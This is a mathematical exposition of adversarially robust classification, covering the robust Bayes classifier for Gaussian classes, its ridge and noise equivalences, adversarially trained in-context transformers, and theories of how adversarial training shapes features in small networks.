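The *robust Bayes classifier* has the lowest possible error under attack for a known data distribution. For two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 adversary, its weights are (Σ\* + τI)⁻¹μ, so it is the standard rule for data with extra variance τ in every direction.

### Deriving the weights

The robust accuracy of a linear classifier is Φ(m/s), where m = wᵀμ − ε‖w‖ is the average score left after the attack and s = √(wᵀΣ\*w) is the standard deviation of the score. Since Φ is increasing, the best weights maximise m/s. Setting the gradient to zero gives

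μ − εw/‖w‖ = (m/s²) Σ\*w.

Multiplying w by a positive constant changes no label, but it multiplies m by that constant and s² by its square. One can therefore choose the length of w so that m = s², which leaves

μ = Σ\*w + (ε/‖w‖)w.

Writing τ for ε/‖w‖ gives the solution and the condition that determines τ:

w = (Σ\* + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ‖(Σ\* + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε.

In coordinates along the principal directions, the left side of the condition squared is the sum of μᵢ²(τ/(σᵢ² + τ))². As τ grows from 0, each fraction rises from 0 toward 1, so the left side rises from 0 toward ‖μ‖, and exactly one τ satisfies the condition for each budget below ‖μ‖. With a budget of ‖μ‖ or more, the adversary can make the two classes identical, and no classifier does better than guessing.

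In the two-feature example (means 1 and 0.3, variances 1 and 0.01), a budget of 0.5 requires

(τ/(1 + τ))² + 0.09(τ/(0.01 + τ))² = 0.25,

so τ is about 0.68 and the weights are about (0.60, 0.44). The mean score is 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.60, and the attack takes away 0.37. Clean accuracy is therefore 88.8% and robust accuracy 72.5%. The standard classifier had 99.9% and 5.7%, and the rule that uses only the first coordinate had 84.1% and 69.1%.

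### The same classifier as a projection

Dan and colleagues restate a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues that describes the best classifier for any norm. The adversary shifts every input of class +1 by −z and every input of class −1 by +z. It chooses z to bring the class means as close together as possible in Mahalanobis distance:

minimise over ‖z‖ ≤ ε: (μ − z)ᵀΣ\*⁻¹(μ − z).

The most robust linear classifier is the standard rule for the shifted means, w = Σ\*⁻¹(μ − z). Its robust accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance between the shifted means.

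For an ℓ2 budget, this is the same classifier as before. At the minimum, z has length ε and the gradient of the distance is parallel to z, so Σ\*⁻¹(μ − z) = z/τ for some positive τ. The left side is w, so z = τw. Substituting this into Σ\*w = μ − z gives (Σ\* + τI)w = μ, and ‖z‖ = ε gives the condition on τ.

In the example, z is about (0.40, 0.30). The shift moves the first mean from 1 to 0.60 and the second from 0.3 to 0.004, which is very small compared with the second coordinate's standard deviation of 0.1. The second coordinate therefore carries almost no information under attack, but giving it some weight still raises robust accuracy from 69.1% to 72.5%, because the adversary has to use part of its budget to neutralise it. A shift of 0.30 in the second coordinate leaves only 0.40 for the first, since 0.30² + 0.40² = 0.50². If the second coordinate had no weight, the adversary could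 use the full 0.50 on the first.

### Why nonlinear classifiers do no better

Suppose the adversary always applies this fixed shift, regardless of the classifier. The problem is then standard classification of two Gaussians with means ±(μ − z) and covariance Σ\*. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can have an accuracy above Φ of half the Mahalanobis distance between those means. Since μ − z = Σ\*w, that half-distance is √(wᵀΣ\*w). An adversary who adapts to the classifier does at least as much damage, so Φ(√(wᵀΣ\*w)) is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

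The linear classifier reaches this limit. Under the worst attack its average score is

wᵀμ − ε‖w‖ = wᵀ(Σ\* + τI)w − τ‖w‖² = wᵀΣ\*w,

and dividing by the standard deviation √(wᵀΣ\*w) gives exactly √(wᵀΣ\*w). Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, sets out the proof in this form and credits the result to earlier work. Kumano also shows that, apart from rescaling, no other linear classifier reaches the limit.

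For equal variances, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove geometrically that for every classifier there is a linear one at least as accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. An attack succeeds on every input within ε of the region that the classifier labels wrongly. Among all regions that contain a given share of a Gaussian cloud, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction, so a flat boundary exposes the fewest inputs. A deep network therefore cannot offer a better trade-off on this data, however much training data or computing power it has.

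In one dimension, Dobriban and colleagues also prove that a classifier with nearly optimal robust error must have a nearly linear boundary. But their bound depends on how far the robust error exceeds the best clean error, rather than the best robust error, so it is informative only when the attack does little damage.

The fixed-shift proof does not extend to three classes. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three equally common Gaussians of variance 1, centred at −1, 0 and 1, and an attack budget of 0.3. For any shift of the three means within the budget, some classifier has an error of at most about 49% on the shifted data. But the best rule that divides the line into three intervals has an error of about 56% under attack. The adversary can push some inputs of the middle class left and others right, which a single shift cannot do. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that interval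 rules are still optimal, but prove it only for some class frequencies and for a restricted family of classifiers.

### Comparison with the likelihood fit

The robust likelihood fit Σ_r also adds variance in every direction. Its formula implies that the addition is (1/λ)(1 + σ\*/σ_r), which always lies between 1/λ and 2/λ. The two corrections thus have a similar shape, and the main difference is their size:

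| Budget ε | Variance the likelihood fit adds to the quiet coordinate | τ | Clean accuracy with τ | Robust accuracy with τ | Robust accuracy of the likelihood fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.046 | 99.0% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.297 | 0.68 | 88.8% | 72.5% | 70.9% |

The likelihood fit adds too much at the two smaller budgets and too little at the largest. Its adversary stretches each class's cloud of points without regard to the other class. The worst attack on a linear classifier instead shifts the whole cloud towards the other class, so the damage depends on how far apart the classes are.

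In the example, the behaviour of τ changes around a budget of 0.3, the mean of the quiet coordinate. A budget well below 0.3 cannot cancel that mean, so τ stays comparable to the quiet variance of 0.01 or smaller. Above 0.3, the adversary can cancel the mean and use the remaining budget on the loud coordinate, so τ rises quickly towards the loud variance. The condition number κ of Σ\* + τI falls from 100 without an adversary to about 67, 19 and 2.4 at the three budgets.

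### When robust and standard classifiers coincide

Adding τ to every variance changes the direction of the weights only if μ has components along principal directions with different variances. If all the variances are equal, or if μ lies along a single principal direction, the standard and robust classifiers' weights both point along μ. In either case, if the classes are equally common, the standard classifier is already the most robust one, so robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

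Dobriban and colleagues show that unequal class frequencies bring back a trade-off even when the variances are equal. The weights still point along μ, but the threshold moves. With variance 1 in every direction and a share π of inputs in class +1, the best rule is

sign( (1 − ε/‖μ‖) xᵀμ − ½ ln((1 − π)/π) ).

The attack weakens the evidence in x, so the robust rule relies more on the class frequencies. In the paper's example, ‖μ‖ = 1, class +1 makes up 20% of inputs, and the attack budget is 0.5. Switching from the standard rule to the robust one doubles the threshold on xᵀμ, from 0.69 to 1.39. This raises clean error from 11.2% to 13.7% but lowers error under attack from 20.8% to 18.6%. Under attack, the standard rule does worse than always answering −1, which has an error of 20%.

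### ℓ∞ adversaries and weak features

When the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the projection problem splits into one problem per coordinate, which is to minimise (μᵢ − zᵢ)²/σᵢ² over |zᵢ| ≤ ε. The adversary cancels any mean no larger than ε and shortens every other mean by ε. The best weights are therefore

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · (|μᵢ| − ε)₊ / σᵢ²,

where (t)₊ is t when t is positive and zero otherwise. Statisticians call this operation on the means soft-thresholding. Dobriban and colleagues derive it for equal variances, with any class frequencies, and show that it is optimal among linear classifiers. For equally common classes, the projection theorem extends the result to unequal variances and to nonlinear classifiers.

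The ℓ∞ rule removes a weak feature completely when its mean is below the budget, while the ℓ2 rule only reduces its weight. In the example, the quiet coordinate has a mean of 0.3, so with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 the best rule uses only the loud coordinate. With a budget of 0.25, the quiet coordinate has a weight of (0.3 − 0.25)/0.01 = 5, compared with 0.75 for the loud one.

The ℓ∞ rule keeps a feature if its mean exceeds the budget, however small its variance, and still divides by the true variance. This is equivalent to multiplying each kept feature's variance by |μᵢ|/(|μᵢ| − ε), so features with small means get the largest increases. This can make the effective covariance less even. If we swap the two means in the example, so that the high-variance coordinate has the mean of 0.3, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raises the effective variances to 6 and 0.0133, and κ rises from 100 to 450. An ℓ2 adversary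 can't raise κ, because adding the same τ to every variance brings their ratios closer to 1.

In a well-known model by Tsipras and colleagues (2018), robustness lowers standard accuracy only because many features have small means. The first feature equals the label with high probability and its opposite otherwise. The other features are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small. Suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can reverse the sign of every weak feature's mean, which reduces the sum's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attack cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that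 uses only this feature keeps 95% accuracy.

No classifier can exceed 95% accuracy against this adversary, because the adversary can shift each weak feature by 0.03. This gives the weak features the same distribution in both classes, leaving only the first feature to distinguish the classes. The robust classifier loses almost five percentage points of clean accuracy by removing the weak features. These features all have the same variance, so covariance plays no part in their removal.

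This result depends on the choice of norm. Cancelling all 10,000 means takes an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would lower the accuracy of the sum only from 99.87% to 99.4%, so the weak features would together form a robust feature.

### Projection onto robust subspaces

A third approach restricts the classifier to a subspace that perturbations barely affect. Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, build on principal component analysis, which projects data onto the few directions that preserve most of its variation. They also limit the subspace's sensitivity, which is the largest ℓ2 length that a perturbation of size 1 can have after the projection.

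For an ℓ∞ perturbation and a one-dimensional subspace, the sensitivity is the sum of the absolute entries of the unit vector along the subspace. It is 1 when the direction is a coordinate axis and √n when it weights all n coordinates equally. A limit on sensitivity therefore favours directions concentrated on a few coordinates. For ℓ2 perturbations, the limit has no effect because every nonzero orthogonal projection has sensitivity 1.

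In their two-Gaussian application, Awasthi and colleagues look for a robust subspace where the variance is low but the projected class means are well separated. Discarding the other directions sacrifices some clean accuracy for robustness. This method is cruder than the robust Bayes classifier because it either keeps or drops each direction. If the mean and covariance are known, no subspace can improve on the projection theorem. However, the same subspace can serve several tasks, and Awasthi and colleagues also use it for clustering. Finding the best subspace is computationally intractable, but they give an efficient algorithm whose error and sensitivity are both within constant factors of the best.

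They also checked whether real images have such subspaces, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 1,024 pixels in each of three colour channels. They described each channel by the strengths of the cosine waves that compose it. A 200-dimensional subspace captured more than 99% of the signal in each channel, with a sensitivity between 19 and 21, moderately below the maximum of √1,024 = 32. The limit on the adversary here applies to the change in each wave's strength rather than in each pixel, so the result is hard to compare with the usual ℓ∞ attacks on images.

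### Noise and ridge regularisation

Adding noise to the training data gives the ℓ2 solution without an adversary. Independent Gaussian noise of variance τ in every coordinate changes the class covariance from Σ\* to Σ\* + τI and leaves the means unchanged, so the best standard classifier for the noisy data has weights (Σ\* + τI)⁻¹μ.

The noise and the attack give the same classifier, but the attack does more harm. In the example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.82 in each coordinate, which is more than the adversary's budget of 0.5, yet the classifier is right on 80.3% of the noisy inputs and only 72.5% of the attacked ones. This is because the adversary always pushes inputs towards the wrong label, while random noise pushes them towards the right one about half the time.

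*Ridge regularisation* adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights to a training objective. Kumano writes the robust Bayes classifier as the solution of

minimise over w: ½wᵀΣ\*w − wᵀμ + (τ/2)‖w‖².

Setting the gradient to zero gives (Σ\* + τI)w = μ. Ridge regression, which predicts the labels ±1 by least squares with a penalty of τ‖w‖², gives the same direction. It replaces Σ\* with the second moment Σ\* + μμᵀ, but the extra term changes only the length of the solution.

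A small change to the penalty covers every norm. The best classifier also minimises

½wᵀΣ\*w − wᵀμ + ε‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. To see why, fix a direction and choose the best length along it. The objective then equals −m²/(2s²), so minimising it maximises m/s. The coefficient of the penalty is now the budget itself. For an ℓ2 adversary, the penalty is the plain length of w, and its gradient supplies the τ = ε/‖w‖ of the original derivation. For an ℓ∞ adversary, it is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the penalty of the *lasso*, a standard method for setting weak coefficients to exactly zero, and it produces the same thresholding here.

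These connections are older than the study of adversarial examples. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training with a small amount of input noise is equivalent to adding a penalty from the same family as ridge regularisation. In 2002, Lanckriet and colleagues designed a classifier for the worst distribution with given means and covariances. When they allowed for error in the estimated covariance, the worst case was the estimate plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Kim, Magnani and Boyd did the same for Fisher's discriminant in 2005 and also allowed for uncertain means, so they looked for the pair of plausible means that are hardest to separate. If each mean can lie anywhere within ε of its estimate and the covariance is known, this is exactly the projection problem above, because shifting every input of a class by the same vector has the same effect as an error in that class's mean.

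### What adversarial training finds

In practice, adversarial training minimises a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, rather than the error rate. For a linear classifier and unlimited data from two equally common Gaussians, this does not change the direction of the weights. The *margin* of an input is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. Under the worst attack, the margin is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. At any fixed s, a loss that decreases with the margin has the lowest average when m is largest, so the best direction maximises m/s. The effective covariance of adversarially trained logistic regression is therefore Σ\* + τI.

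Dobriban and colleagues prove this for equal variances, and the argument above extends it to any covariance. They also claim that a convex loss gives a threshold of zero when the classes are not equally common. That cannot be right in general, because logistic regression without an adversary learns a threshold that depends on the class frequencies. In their proof, they treat the average label as zero, which is true only when the classes are equally common.

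Kumano asked whether a network could learn the robust rule once and then apply it to new problems. The network is a *transformer*, which takes a sequence of items and, in each layer, updates every item using a weighted combination of the others. Here the sequence contains N labelled inputs, called demonstrations, followed by one unlabelled input, the query. The adversary perturbs only the query. The network must infer the task from the demonstrations without changing its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*.

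Every task uses the same μ and Σ\* but applies a new random rotation to both classes. The network can therefore learn the shared means and variances during training, but it must infer from the demonstrations which directions have high variance and which have low variance. Kumano's theory covers linear transformers, which omit the usual nonlinear step in computing the combination weights. Their output is a linear function of the query, with coefficients that depend on the demonstrations.

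The theory requires a nonzero μ, a covariance with positive variance in every direction and a budget smaller than ‖μ‖. The loss must be decreasing and convex with bounded first and second derivatives, like the logistic loss. The network also needs at least r layers, where r is the number of different variances among the principal directions along which μ has a component. Each extra layer can multiply by the covariance once more, so a network with L layers can form combinations of μ, Σ\*μ, Σ\*²μ, …, Σ\*ᴸ⁻¹μ. The robust weights are a combination of the first r of these vectors.

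Under these conditions, Kumano proves that a network that minimizes the adversarial training loss over T tasks has, with high probability, a robust error within a constant times 1/√T + 1/N of the best possible on every rotation. Standard training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, as long as the budget is positive and r is at least 2. If r = 1, μ lies along a principal direction or the relevant variances are equal, so the standard and robust rules are the same and there is no gap.

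The theorem describes the network with the lowest loss but does not guarantee that training finds it. Kumano proves convergence only for two layers and r of at most 2, with all but one of the parameter matrices held fixed. The shared μ and Σ\* also limit the result. The network's fixed parameters encode a single value of τ, and a new task with more distant classes or different variances would need a different value.

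Kumano tested the theory on 100-dimensional data in which only ten coordinates carried information. Their means rose from 0.1 to 1 and their variances from 0.01 to 10, so the standard rule gives the coordinate with the smallest mean 100 times the weight of the one with the largest. The ℓ2 budget was 0.8. For these settings the robust Bayes condition gives τ ≈ 1.02, and the last row of the table shows the accuracies that the Gaussian formulas predict for the two exact rules. The other rows show Kumano's averages for ten-layer networks trained on 1,000 tasks:

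| Demonstrations | Standard training: clean | Standard training: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Exact rules | 99.3% | 5.4% | 94.3% | 77.8% |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the adversarially trained networks came within 0.3 percentage points of the robust Bayes classifier on both measures. The standard networks were further from their own limit, and their robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs. More demonstrations made the standard networks more accurate on clean queries but, on average, easier to attack, as expected if they were learning to rely on the quiet coordinates.

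Kumano also compared the networks' weights with the robust Bayes weights. With 40,000 tasks and 100,000 demonstrations per task, the cosine between the two directions approached 1 at ten layers, so the networks had learned the rule itself, not just matched its accuracy. Two layers were already nearly optimal, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary. These networks had only four trainable numbers per layer, arranged to treat all rotations alike, which makes the rule much easier to find than in an unrestricted transformer.

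In the final experiment, Kumano used six-layer transformers with the usual nonlinear attention on photographs reduced to their leading principal components. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object not seen in training, using 50 demonstrations of each. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The adversarial networks started from the trained standard ones, so they had more training. The results support the transfer of robustness to new tasks, but Kumano measured only accuracy, so they do not test whether the networks weight directions by anything like (Σ\* + τI)⁻¹μ.

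## Theory of robust feature learning in small nonlinear networks

A linear classifier only weights the coordinates of its input, so adversarial training can shrink or remove a fragile coordinate's weight but cannot create a new feature. A network with a hidden layer learns its own features, so adversarial training might give a fragile feature less weight, remove it, or make the network learn features that standard training would have left out. Theorists have derived each of these outcomes in some small model, and which one occurs depends mostly on their assumptions about the data.

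### Kernel models, where the features stay fixed

A kernel model is nonlinear, but training does not change its features. A rule chosen in advance turns the input x into a long, possibly infinite list of features φ(x), and the model predicts with a weighted sum of them. The *tangent kernel*, which approximates a network by a linear model around its initial weights, works this way. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb φ(x) instead of x, by a length of at most δ. Their task is regression with squared loss. The worst perturbation points along the weights and moves the prediction f(x) away from the target y by δ‖f‖, where ‖f‖ is the length of the weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

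(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)² = (y − f(x))² + 2δ|y − f(x)|·‖f‖ + δ²‖f‖².

The last term is an ordinary ridge penalty. The middle term penalises the weights more heavily when the errors are large, so the regularisation gets stronger on noisy data without any tuning. With n samples, noise of size σ and a true function of norm R, Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to σR/√n when δ shrinks like 1/√n. Kernel ridge regression matches this only if its penalty depends on the ratio of σ to R. Otherwise its bound is proportional to (σ² + R²)/√n.

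The solution is also that of a ridge regression in which each sample has its own weight. Adversarial training thus adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of the features' weighted second-moment matrix, much as the robust Gaussian classifier adds τ to every variance. It can only have a damping effect because the features are fixed and the penalty is an ℓ2 norm.

The guarantee covers any attack on the input that moves φ(x) by at most δ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), this means input perturbations of squared length up to (1/γ) ln(2/(2 − δ²)). The paper's table has δ in place of δ², which overstates the protected radius when δ is below 1.

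On a data set of abalone measurements, the adversarial kernel model and a tuned ridge model both explained 57% of the variance in clean test data. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 on the inputs, the adversarial model still explained 39% and the ridge model 26%. With δ fixed at 0.1, the adversarial model explained less of the variance on clean data (38%) but lost little under the same attack (35%).

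### Strong, sparse features and weak, dense ones

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse a network that can classify its data in two different ways. An image in their model is a set of patches, each a list of numbers. Every class has a robust feature vector u and a non-robust feature vector v. All these vectors have length 1, and each lies along its own coordinate axis. A patch contains one of the two features of the image's class:

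αu + noise, or βv + noise.

The robust feature u has strength α, which is much larger than the strength β of the non-robust feature v, but few patches contain u and many contain v. A cat's ears, for example, are conspicuous but fill only a few patches, while its faint fur texture may fill many. The adversary's ℓ∞ budget ε is at least about as large as β and much smaller than α, so the adversary can erase v from every patch but can only weaken u. The formal density assumption is that the sum of β^τ over the non-robust patches is much larger than the sum of α^τ over the robust ones, for some power τ of at least 3.

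The network is convolutional: it applies the same weight vectors, called filters, to every patch. Each class has its own filters, and its score is the sum of their responses over all patches. A response is the dot product of a filter and a patch, passed through a smoothed ReLU. The plain ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The smoothed version grows as the cube of the input for small positive inputs and linearly for larger ones.

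A network that has learned only v or only u classifies clean images almost perfectly. The standard loss therefore has both fragile and robust minima, and the course of training determines which one the network reaches.

Each filter stays close to a combination Au + Bv, where A and B start at small random values. Early in standard training, the coefficients grow at rates proportional to

A² × (the sum of α³ over robust patches) and B² × (the sum of β³ over non-robust patches).

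The cubes arise because the slope of the cubic activation at an input of αA is proportional to (αA)², and the gradient multiplies this slope by the patch's strength α once more. Each coefficient grows at a rate that rises with its square, so a small lead quickly becomes large.

The simulation by Li and Li has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1, so the two sums are 8 and 15. If A and B start out equal and follow these rates continuously, A has only about doubled by the time B diverges. In the real network, the loss falls close to zero around then, so the gradient nearly vanishes and A stays small.

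Standard training therefore favours the feature with the larger total response, whether or not it is fragile. In the simulation, which feature has the larger response depends on the activation. With a fourth power instead of a cube, the sums would be 16 for the robust feature and 15 for the fragile one, and the robust feature would grow slightly faster.

Adversarial training begins the same way. Its attack is a single step along the gradient, capped at ε. Small filters produce small gradients, so at first the attack barely changes the images. As B grows, the attack reaches full strength and cancels v in every patch, which stops B from growing. The same attack can lower the strength of u only from α to α − ε, the same subtraction as in the ℓ∞ thresholding rule for Gaussians. A therefore keeps growing, at a rate that depends on (α − ε)³ when the attack is strongest, and eventually exceeds B.

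With the simulation's budget of 1.2, that cube is about 0.5, compared with 8 on clean images. The robust feature can therefore still grow, but much more slowly than it would without an adversary, while the non-robust feature no longer grows. Until about epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the simulated network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Then the robust features and robust accuracy began to rise together.

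This is re-learning because the network acquires strong features that standard training leaves near their starting values. The network does not erase v, which it has partly learned by then. This outcome depends on the assumption that either feature alone identifies the class. The same assumption explains why robustness does not reduce clean accuracy in this model, although it does in the Gaussian models.

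The main theorem states that the trained network withstands every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget, which cannot be right for the network as defined. The adversary can change all patches at once, so it can add the robust feature of a wrong class to each of them at strength ε. Consider a network in the simulation's setting that has learned only robust features, equally well for both classes. If its input contains the wrong class's feature in sixteen patches at strength 1.2 and the right class's feature in one patch at strength 2, the wrong class scores higher both where the activation is cubic (27.6 against 8) and where it is nearly linear (about 19 against 2).

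The density assumption makes this problem general. If many faint patches containing v outweigh a few strong ones, so do many faint patches that the adversary fills with another class's u. The attack used in training only lowers the correct class's score, so the network never trains on such images. Robust accuracy rose in the simulation, so the attack used for testing may have missed this perturbation. The objection refutes the claim of complete robustness but not the explanation of why training switches from v to u.

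Li and Li also write that their results extend easily to ℓ2 budgets, but that can hold only if each patch has its own budget. With one ℓ2 budget for the whole image, cancelling v in fifteen patches takes a perturbation of length √15 ≈ 3.9, while cancelling u takes only 2, so the dense feature would be the more robust one.

They then tested the theory on two digit-image datasets, MNIST and SVHN, and on CIFAR-10. For each image, they constructed another that produces nearly the same hidden-layer activations in a trained network. They used images matched in a standard network to represent non-robust features and images matched in an adversarially trained network to represent robust ones. During standard training, new networks became more accurate on the non-robust set than on the robust set, and adversarial training reversed this. The result fits the theory, but it may partly reflect similarities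 between networks trained the same way. The experiment also does not test whether robust features in photographs are strong and sparse.

### Feature purification

A network can block the attack on all patches by ignoring weak inputs altogether. Such thresholds are central to an earlier theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, which shares an author with the patch model. Each of its inputs is a combination of a few vectors from a dictionary:

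x = z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_dM_d + noise.

The dictionary vectors Mⱼ are perpendicular and have length 1. In any input, only about k of the d coefficients zⱼ are nonzero, and these usually have a size of about 1/√k. The label is the sign of c₁z₁ + … + c_dz_d, where every cⱼ has a size of about 1, so all the dictionary features affect the label about equally.

The obvious linear classifier gives Mⱼ the weight cⱼ. Its typical score is about 1 and its weight vector has length about √d, so an ℓ2 perturbation of about 1/√d can change the label. A network can do better by ignoring every coefficient below about 1/(2√k). It then depends on only about k coefficients at a time and can withstand perturbations up to nearly 1/√k. Leaving constants aside, for d = 10,000 and k = 28 this raises the tolerable perturbation from 0.01 to about 0.19.

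Standard training does not find this network, even with unlimited data. It produces hidden units with weights of roughly

Mⱼ + (k/d) × (the sum of cᵢMᵢ over all the other dictionary vectors).

The first part is a pure feature, and Allen-Zhu and Li call the second a *dense mixture*. A natural input contains few dictionary vectors, so it changes the mixture's response by only about k/d, or 0.003 in the example. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture changes it by k/√d, or 0.28, because all d small terms add up. The perturbation also shifts all the active units towards the same label.

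The mixture comes from gradient descent. Each step moves a unit's weights towards inputs of one label and away from inputs of the other, and on average these changes point along the sum of all the cᵢMᵢ. Since the mixture hardly affects clean inputs, nothing in standard training removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that it would build up even if training began with pure features.

They prove that the standard network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy against perturbations only slightly smaller than 1/√k. Further training on attacked inputs makes it almost perfectly robust at a similar budget, although the total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared norm. Training against a one-step attack protects the network against every attack of that size. By contrast, tangent kernels and fixed-degree polynomials do little better than guessing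 under a small ℓ∞ attack, even when a linear classifier can separate the clean data perfectly.

Feature purification predicts that adversarial training removes a small part of each feature but otherwise keeps the network's features and adds no new ones. This prediction assumes that the data are sparse and that adversarial training starts from a network already trained on clean inputs.

Covariance plays almost no part in this theory. Every dictionary direction has a variance of about 1/d, so the condition number κ stays below a fixed constant, and the Gaussian theory would predict little difference between standard and robust training. Allen-Zhu and Li note that standard training reaches the best robust accuracy on Gaussian-like data with nearly equal variances. Their network is vulnerable because natural inputs are sparse and attacks are not, and a covariance matrix does not capture sparsity.

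Starting adversarial training from a standard-trained network also seems harmless in practice. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ResNet-34, a deep image network, on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ2 attack of size 1. Adversarial training from random weights gave 42.3% robust and 64.3% clean accuracy, and starting from a standard network's weights gave 42.2% robust and 65.5% clean accuracy. Before adversarial training, the standard network had 0.0% robust and 93.9% clean accuracy.

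They also compared each unit's weights before and after adversarial training and found them closely aligned, as the theory predicts. In ResNet-34, however, they stopped adversarial training as soon as robust accuracy reached its target, because units can drift or exchange roles if training continues. Early stopping may therefore explain part of the alignment.

### When the standard features are enough

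In some problems, a robust predictor needs no features beyond those of a standard one. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study regression problems in which the expected target depends on the input only through k projections:

E[y | x] = g(u₁ᵀx, …, u_kᵀx).

This is a *multi-index model*. The directions u₁, …, u_k are unknown, and k is much smaller than the input dimension d. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget and tries to maximise the squared error. The main theorem is that if the target and the input's projections onto these directions are independent of the rest of the input, then for any predictor f, some function of the k projections alone does at least as well under attack.

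The proof replaces f with its average over the irrelevant directions. For a fixed target, fixed relevant projections and a fixed perturbation within the relevant directions, the predictions of f vary around the averaged prediction, and this variation can only add to the expected squared error. An adversary who knows and can perturb the irrelevant coordinates raises the error of f at least as much as this fixed perturbation does. The average therefore has an adversarial loss no higher than that of f.

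This suggests a two-stage training method in which standard training finds the k directions and stores them in the first layer, and adversarial training then adjusts only the second layer. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for the second stage does not depend on d. Some of the k directions may be fragile, and the second stage can reduce their influence without changing the first layer, so the robust network should have the same features as the standard one but weight them differently.

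The experiment tested the method on single-index problems (k = 1) with 100-dimensional Gaussian inputs, 100 hidden units and an ℓ2 budget of 1. For all three functions g, starting from a first layer trained on clean data gave a lower adversarial test error than training every layer adversarially from random weights. Each training step used new samples, so overfitting does not explain the difference. The experiment was small, with three runs per setting, but it suggests that the right directions can be hard to find by adversarial training from scratch.

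This theorem does not cover data like the patch model of Li and Li, because the robust and non-robust features in that model both depend on the class and so are not independent. Li and Li's standard network also learns only one of the two useful directions, while the two-stage method needs a first layer that covers all k directions.

Correlated inputs also break the result. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, a target equal to u₁ᵀx and linear predictors. They find that the robust weights have the form

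w = (Σ + aεI)⁻¹Σu₁, for some positive a.

This is the same damping as in the robust Gaussian classifier, with Σu₁, the covariance between input and target, in place of the class mean μ. Suppose the target is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.01, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. The standard predictor weights both coordinates equally, but the robust one gives x₂ only about 14% of the weight it gives x₁.

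The formula needs a qualification for small budgets, because when the target contains no noise, as here, the standard weights remain exactly optimal up to a budget of about 0.11. An ℓ∞ adversary can change the best direction even when the inputs are uncorrelated, as it can for two Gaussian classes.

### Superposition and the overlap matrix

A hidden layer may also have too few dimensions for all the features. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to explain Gorton and Lewis's 2025 finding that adversarial training reduces this overlap. Elimadi's model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden values, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of trainable constants. The inputs are themselves the features, so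 training determines which features the network stores but does not form new ones.

Substituting h into the reconstruction gives ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The diagonal entries of the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW are the squared lengths of the features' directions, and the other entries are the overlaps between pairs of directions. The matrix describes the stored features much as a covariance matrix describes the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the nonzero eigenvalues of WᵀW are proportional to those of the activation covariance. Elimadi prints the matrix as WWᵀ, but that matrix compares the 20 hidden dimensions, not the features.

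The eigenvalues of WᵀW also show why overlap helps an adversary. A perturbation δ changes the reconstruction by WᵀWδ before the constants and the ReLU are applied. If 100 directions of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues add up to 100 and at most 20 are nonzero, so at least one is 5 or more. Some perturbation of length 1 therefore changes the reconstruction by at least 5. With 30 directions instead of 100, this lower bound is 1.5.

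Overlap does the least harm when two features point in opposite directions. If only one of them is present, it gives the other a negative value, which the ReLU turns into zero. Elimadi scales every direction to length 1 and measures a feature's *interference* as the sum of its overlaps with all other features. A feature with one exact opposite and no other overlaps has an interference of −1.

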